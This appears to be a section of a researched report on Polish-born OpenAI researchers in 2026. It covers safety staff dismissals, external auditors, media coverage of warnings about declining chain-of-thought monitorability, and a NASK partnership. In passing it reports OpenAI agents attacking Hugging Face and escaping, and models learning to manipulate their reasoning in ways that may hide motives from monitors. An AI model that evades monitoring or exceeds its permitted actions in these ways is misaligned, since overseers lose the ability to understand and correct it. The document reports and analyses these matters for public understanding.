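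The Foundation also has a conflict of interest. Much of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so it has more to give away if the company grows quickly and could lose money in a long slowdown. The conflict is more serious for model safety, where an institution that depends on the Foundation's grants might have to publish bad news about OpenAI's models. It is no reason to object to grants for air filters or a hospital's computer security.

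### Kaiser on speed and AGI

Kaiser also discussed the pace of AI by analogy with an older technology, in his case the car. The podcast *The Brain Behind OpenAI & Google*, published on 23 December 2025, introduced him as a lead researcher at OpenAI. Asked about AGI, he said he doesn't like the term, then discussed reasoning models and their effects in the workplace.

His dislike of the term "AGI" resembles Pachocki's dissatisfaction with its usual definitions. To agree on when to stop, labs need a criterion they can measure, and "AGI" is a poor one when senior researchers at one company disagree about what it means or whether to use it.

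Most of the conversation, which lasts more than an hour and a half, is about how the technology works and how far it can go. It covers reasoning models as the next big breakthrough after the Transformer, their potential to speed up science, and the shortage of chips and energy. Kaiser has said much less about safety than Pachocki or Zaremba, but that isn't evidence of either alarm or complacency.

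### Korbak's dismissal

At OpenAI, Korbak worked on the problem that worries Pachocki most. He studied chain-of-thought monitoring and helped look for the root cause of its decline in models of GPT-6 Astra's class. He also co-wrote the company's safety strategy. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company let the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact.

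Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and had coined the term "pacing". Balesni had helped found the evaluation group Apollo Research and had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The three had started the 2025 monitorability paper before they joined OpenAI.

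The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

A week later, Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety had called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard had taken his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason the company gave was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it gave this reason only verbally, without saying what he had done wrong or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Petryszyn (2026) reported in *Zwolniony z OpenAI Polak ostrzega* that Korbak thinks the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

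The other two gave different accounts. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied sharing any. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had permission to use the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it hadn't done so. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

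On 8 October the three published an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny giving The Information the material for an article about a supposed new design that would make models harder to monitor. They say they had no motive to leak it, because the article undermined their own efforts to get several companies to limit such designs. They warn that their abrupt dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they ask OpenAI for three things:

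1. It should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company.
2. While it relies on monitoring for safety, it should not go ahead with developments that make frontier models harder to monitor.
3. It should let its researchers talk openly with outside safety organisations, under clear rules.

The second request goes further than Pachocki's proposal. He wants developers to agree on common limits, whereas his former colleagues ask OpenAI and other frontier labs to each hold back whether or not their rivals do. The letter does quote him approvingly on the decline of chain-of-thought monitoring.

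OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

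OpenAI said in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

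The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Korbak could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule. The letter says he "made every effort" to follow the policies as they stood at the time, which is a little weaker than saying he followed them. But it also says OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time", while the company calls them clear. If no clear rule existed when Korbak spoke to METR, the charge looks much worse for OpenAI than for him.

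OpenAI could help settle this by naming the rules and when it introduced them, without revealing any of the sensitive information. When Forlini's article appeared on 9 October, the company had not disclosed its specific reasons. It may have had legal or privacy grounds for withholding them, but outsiders could not check the charge.

The evidence about OpenAI's motive is mixed. The company dismissed three safety researchers at once, two of whom had worked on an investigation that embarrassed it, which is suspicious. But the complaint against Wang, even as she describes it, had nothing to do with METR. Even without knowing who was right, employees could be discouraged from talking to outsiders, because they had seen three colleagues dismissed and did not know exactly why.

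### What became of the outside auditors

OpenAI continued working with METR, although the three had feared it would use their dismissal as a reason to stop. On 16 November, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would become its first "embedded assessors". This is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted to be rid of METR. The letter had also warned of "much more limited access and scope", a concern that proved better founded.

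On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The assessors can see some internal models and training processes and publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reported that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

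OpenAI said that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased that OpenAI was admitting credible groups without being forced to, but agreed that the programme fell short of the promise.

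The restriction on conversations may matter most. An assessor with access to a model can test for problems it already suspects, but often only an employee can point out a problem that nobody outside has thought of. The dismissals were also most likely to discourage this kind of informal contact.

### Mądry's return

Mądry left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on AI's economic effects. By early November he was returning to OpenAI, this time to work on the dangers of AI alongside Pachocki. Money.pl's *Polak wraca do giganta AI. "To czas daleko idącej ostrożności"* (2026) announced the move on 1 November with an interview in its Biznes Klasa series. The quotation in the headline means "This is a time for far-reaching caution."

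A second article based on the interview, Money.pl's *"Nikt nie jest przygotowany". Polak wrócił do OpenAI i ostrzega* (2026), reported Mądry's warnings alongside Pachocki's fear that nobody is prepared for the pace of AI. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mądry, who founded its catastrophic-risk team, were both publicly calling for caution within weeks of the company's dispute with Korbak.

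Mądry's return gives OpenAI someone with experience in catastrophic risks, but it again raises the question of how much authority he will have. Money.pl describes his new job as work on AI's dangers alongside Pachocki, which could mean anything from advising on research to helping decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release. The job will be a much stronger check on the company if it gives him some power over those decisions.

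He also discussed a possible investment bubble. Money.pl reported his views in *"Ktoś straci pieniądze". Polak z OpenAI o ryzyku bańki* (2026), whose headline begins "Someone will lose money." The article put OpenAI's value at $1.3 trillion, Anthropic's at nearly $1 trillion, and investment in AI at 3.6 per cent of US economic output. A market correction is a very different danger from losing control of an AI system, but the two are connected because investors who have paid such prices expect rapid growth, which makes it harder for a lab to pause for long.

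## Ties to Poland and use by Polish media and government

### From Gdynia, Warsaw and Wrocław

Pachocki and Sidor went to the same secondary school in Gdynia, Poland. Pachocki's teacher there was Ryszard Szubartowski, who has coached many medallists in informatics olympiads, which are timed contests where pupils write programs to solve hard problems. The narrator of This is IT's 2025 interview credits Pachocki with six wins or top placings at international olympiads.

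Pachocki said in that interview that programming tasks fascinated him because they specified a program's input and required output exactly, but how to get from one to the other was not obvious. This interest led him to theoretical computer science, where researchers prove what computers can and cannot compute. He and Zaremba studied at the University of Warsaw, while Mądry and Kaiser studied at the University of Wrocław. All four went abroad for their doctorates.

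Some of the group's ties formed outside Poland. Pachocki first knew of Mądry through Mądry's work at MIT on maximum flow, the problem of sending as much as possible through a network whose links have limited capacity. Pachocki had liked the problem since his contest days. The two became close when Pachocki was a researcher at Harvard. Both complained that nobody could prove that training had found the best settings for a neural network, whereas in their old field they could prove that an algorithm worked. They wondered whether they could build a better theory of deep learning.

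Pachocki's 2026 case for slowing down rests partly on the lack of a theory that predicts how models generalise, so the problem evidently remains unsolved. His training in Polish olympiads is not enough to explain his caution, since many people with the same training went on to build AI as fast as they could. But he was dissatisfied with systems that work for reasons nobody can prove long before he began giving public warnings.

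### Present ties

There is much less evidence of current personal ties. Tubegraph, a site that publishes machine-made video summaries, reports that Zaremba gives money to his old secondary school in Kluczbork, in southern Poland, to help bright pupils who might otherwise lack opportunities. The summary, of a long interview in Polish, misspells his surname and garbles the name of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the claim needs confirmation from Zaremba or the school.

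Comparable evidence is lacking for the other five. Science in Poland's 2024 report on Pachocki's promotion mentions his Warsaw degree but no current post in Poland. Ties may still exist, because a guest lecture or informal advice to a university can leave little public record.

The same report calls Pachocki "currently" a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, but by his own account he held that post before he joined OpenAI in 2017.

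Notes from Poland (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was buying Neptune.ai, a Polish-founded start-up whose software tracks the training of AI models and compares experiments. Such tools could help researchers notice when a training run goes wrong, but OpenAI's stated reason for the purchase was to support "progress in frontier research". The purchase is not evidence that any of the six works with a Polish institution.

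### "A Pole from OpenAI"

Science in Poland, which belongs to the Polish Press Agency, treated Pachocki's promotion mainly as a career success. It named Zaremba, Sidor and Mądry as other Poles in high positions at OpenAI, but not Kaiser. It mentioned safety when it reported Altman's praise of Pachocki and when it described Mądry's Preparedness team as the one responsible for AI safety, although OpenAI had more than one team working on it.

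By autumn 2026 Polish media were covering the warnings themselves, often with the researcher's nationality in the headline. Rzeczpospolita's *Polak z OpenAI bije na alarm* (2026), "A Pole from OpenAI sounds the alarm", is about Pachocki. A month later the same daily covered Korbak's dismissal in *OpenAI wyrzuca Polaka dbającego o bezpieczeństwo* (2026), "OpenAI throws out a Pole who looked after safety". Money.pl then published three articles in four days from its interview with Mądry, all with headlines that call him a Pole without naming him.

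This is ordinary journalism, and it probably brings AI safety to readers who would otherwise skip it. But the label covers a chief scientist, a professor returning to the company and a researcher it had just dismissed. Readers who see only the headlines could easily mistake them for one person, or for a group with one message.

One Money.pl headline could lead readers to attribute Pachocki's words to Mądry. It reads, in translation, "'Nobody is prepared'. A Pole has returned to OpenAI and warns". Mądry is the Pole who returned, but the quoted words come from Pachocki's September essay, as Money.pl makes clear in its description of the article.

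### How Rzeczpospolita reported *An Alien Mind*

Michał Duszczyk's article for Rzeczpospolita appeared the day after Pachocki published the essay. It conveys the main points but states several details more strongly than the essay does.

| Subject | Pachocki's essay | Rzeczpospolita |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | OpenAI can rely on it less and less | It is becoming useless |
| What models do with their reasoning | They are getting better at reasoning about it and manipulating it | They learn to manipulate it deliberately and can hide their real motives |
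| What labs should do | Slow down together when confidence in safety falls behind, with no call for an immediate stop | Freeze research on new generations of models, or at least slow it considerably |

The most important difference concerns motives. In September, Duszczyk wrote that Pachocki's observation means "in practice" that models hide their motives, so a careful reader could tell that this was an interpretation. In the October article on Korbak, Rzeczpospolita presented this interpretation as a finding by OpenAI's chief scientist. It reported that Pachocki had raised the alarm that models were beginning to manipulate their chain of thought, "deliberately hiding" their motives from engineers.

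Monitoring can fail even when a model hides nothing, as in two of the three reasons Pachocki gives for its decline. An engineer who believed the newspaper's version might look only for lies and miss other problems. The inference does have some basis, since a model that can manipulate its own reasoning could use that ability to hide something, and Pachocki does worry about reasoning that sounds decent while serving another goal.

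The October article has smaller faults of the same kind. Its displayed headline calls Korbak a "scapegoat" for the escape of OpenAI's agents, but the company accused him of mishandling information and did not blame him for the escape. Korbak had written, "Talking to METR was my job." The article quoted him in Polish as saying it was his "direct professional duty", which is grander and more legalistic. The article did report OpenAI's denial that the dismissals were retaliation.

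Warsaw Business Journal's *Polish scientist at OpenAI proposes limit to development of AI* (2026) described Pachocki's November proposal more carefully. It said that the agreement would be voluntary, that perplexity was only one possible benchmark, and that he had specified no thresholds or timetable. But even this article turned his remark that a new avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably come in 2027 into a warning that AI could begin accelerating its own development that year.

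### Who counts as a Pole at OpenAI?

In his October article, Duszczyk also described Korbak's departure as a loss to the Polish group at OpenAI. He counted Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led the company's work on robotics and consumer hardware, among "our compatriots". Kalinowski is an American engineer who studied at Stanford and worked at Apple and Meta. Duszczyk does not say where she was born, and her Polish surname is poor evidence that she was born in Poland.

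According to Rzeczpospolita, she resigned in 2026 over a contract with the Pentagon to put OpenAI's models on classified military networks without adequate oversight. Her resignation is relevant to safety and belongs in an account of dissent at OpenAI, but it does not qualify her for a list of people born in Poland.

Jerry Tworek is a safer inclusion on the list. Duszczyk calls him a Polish engineer, though he gives no birthplace here either. Tworek left to found Core Automation, a start-up that wants to build systems that keep learning and need less data. Zaremba is from Kluczbork, so he belongs on the list, but the article describes him as holding a key position "inside the organisation" without explaining that he now works at the OpenAI Foundation.

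### The long interviews

The Polish YouTube channel This is IT has interviewed Zaremba, Sidor and Pachocki. The Zaremba interview lasts nearly two hours. The Pachocki interview lasts 40 minutes and has had about 125,000 views.

The channel openly expresses national pride. Its narrator introduced Pachocki as the leader of all the scientists at "the most important company on Earth", and the host asked whether he felt he was one of the world's most influential scientists. Pachocki doubted that this would be fair, since OpenAI publishes few papers. When the host asked whether he still drew on the values he had learned from Szubartowski and in Gdynia, he said he did and turned to OpenAI's mission. He said that with so much competition and business around him, he had to remember to keep working to understand how models work and how to make them beneficial.

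Zaremba discusses risk more fully in his interview, which seems to date from 2024. In Tubegraph's summary, he divides the dangers into misuse, a race between organisations, and accidents caused by carelessness or misaligned goals. He expected misuse to be the priority for the next year or two. For example, about 30,000 scientists could already synthesise a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and AI might greatly increase that number.

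He also predicted that AI able to run whole organisations would probably arrive in less than ten years. He thought international cooperation might be essential for survival once machines were clearly smarter than people. By the end, viewers had heard a co-founder of OpenAI take catastrophic risk seriously, well before the headlines of 2026.

### NASK and the router flaws

The best-documented link between OpenAI and the Polish state is through NASK, the state research institute for networks and cybersecurity. NASK operates CERT Polska, the national team that responds to cyberattacks, and the AI Safety Research Center, which serves as Poland's AI safety institute. According to the OECD, NASK announced the centre in December 2024, when it converted its existing AI division. This was well before Pachocki published his essays.

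In July 2026 NASK gained access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for finding and analysing security flaws. Rzeczpospolita's *USA otworzyły Polsce dostęp do potężnej technologii AI* (2026) called it a "secret weapon" and said that NASK had joined an elite group. Interia Biznes' *Polska z dostępem do OpenAI* (2026) described Poland as the third country in the world with access, while CentrumXP (2026) described it as the third in Europe. OpenAI has since listed eight countries, including Poland, and EU institutions as the partners with which it set up such cybersecurity partnerships within about a month.

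CERT Polska used the access to search for flaws in RouterOS, the software on routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik. Its researchers built an isolated laboratory of machines running RouterOS, then used AI agents to run the laboratory and search systematically. CERT Polska (2026) says that it used two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5-cyber and GPT-5.6-sol, and that its researchers chose the areas to search and supervised the work.

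They found six vulnerabilities. An attacker could combine two of them to take full control of a router without a password if the router's SSH service, used for remote administration, was open to the internet. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska said these stopped the attacks it had seen.

eSecurity Planet's *MikroTik RouterOS Vulnerabilities Actively Exploited via SSH* (2026) reports successful attacks from at least 2 September, a day before the fixes came out. A router might already have been compromised when its owner installed the update, so administrators also had to check for signs of a break-in.

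This is an example of the defensive use of AI that Pachocki considers the best argument for developing it quickly. It also supports Zaremba's view that better models are only part of the answer, because a model can help find a flaw, but the manufacturer still has to write a fix and thousands of router owners have to install it.

### The October agreement

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI and NASK announced a wider agreement. They plan to study how to evaluate more advanced AI systems, find their weaknesses and strengthen their safeguards. NASK's director, Radosław Nielek, said that AI safety "cannot be achieved in isolation". His centre also works on detecting AI-generated content, on malicious uses of AI and on problems that arise in languages other than English.

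The agreement between OpenAI and NASK is best understood as a promise to work out a collaboration, though some press reports made the joint research sound settled. Stasiuk (2026), in *OpenAI i NASK łączą siły*, wrote that OpenAI and NASK would jointly analyse the abilities and dangers of increasingly advanced models. OpenAI used weaker wording, describing an agreement "to explore collaboration". EconoTimes' *Poland’s NASK and OpenAI Sign Pact to Explore AI Safety Research* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no budget, timetable, first projects or testing methods, and named no models for NASK to assess.

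How useful it becomes will depend on what NASK gets to see and whether it can publish unfavorable findings. NASK is a state institute, so it doesn't need grants from OpenAI or the OpenAI Foundation, which is an advantage over some other evaluators. But NASK's CERT Polska team now uses OpenAI's security models, and NASK may hesitate to embarrass the company if it wants to keep that access.

Two weeks earlier, Korbak and his two colleagues had asked OpenAI to let its researchers talk openly with outside safety organisations. NASK is one, but neither Stasiuk nor EconoTimes reports any rules on whom NASK's staff may talk to at OpenAI.

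### Talent and policy

The Polish government has known members of the group for years. Altman and Zaremba visited the prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. The meeting shows that Zaremba had access to the government, but not that anyone followed his advice.

According to Tubegraph's summary, Zaremba called the Polish government's AI fund of 40 million złoty, roughly $10 million, "very little" for a country with such clever programmers. He expected governments to realise that investment in AI was crucial to their geopolitical position. A minister could accept this argument for building more AI in Poland without sharing his views on risk.

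OpenAI also uses its Polish staff as an argument. Tom Duff Gordon, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said that many of Poland's scientists "have helped lead OpenAI's own research". Stanciuc (2026) quotes the remark in *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland’s NASK institute* and sees the deal as part of the company's effort to shape how governments test and regulate advanced AI. In Stasiuk's report, Duff Gordon adds that Polish experts can help test safety measures and check the assumptions behind them. This is closer to a safety argument, but it comes from a company praising its partner's country.

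There is much less evidence that Polish officials have acted on what the researchers say about safety. Pachocki had called for slower development nearly seven weeks before the NASK agreement, but neither Stasiuk nor EconoTimes mentions him or his proposal in connection with it. When he proposed common limits in November, Warsaw Business Journal discussed them alongside the American debate over federal standards and mentioned no Polish response, though a short news item could easily omit one.

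Testing models with NASK is compatible with Pachocki's views, but his call for enforced standards and common limits goes considerably further. A government acting on that call might press for binding limits in the European Union or give its safety institute the power to inspect models before release. The agreement with NASK, as announced, includes neither measure.
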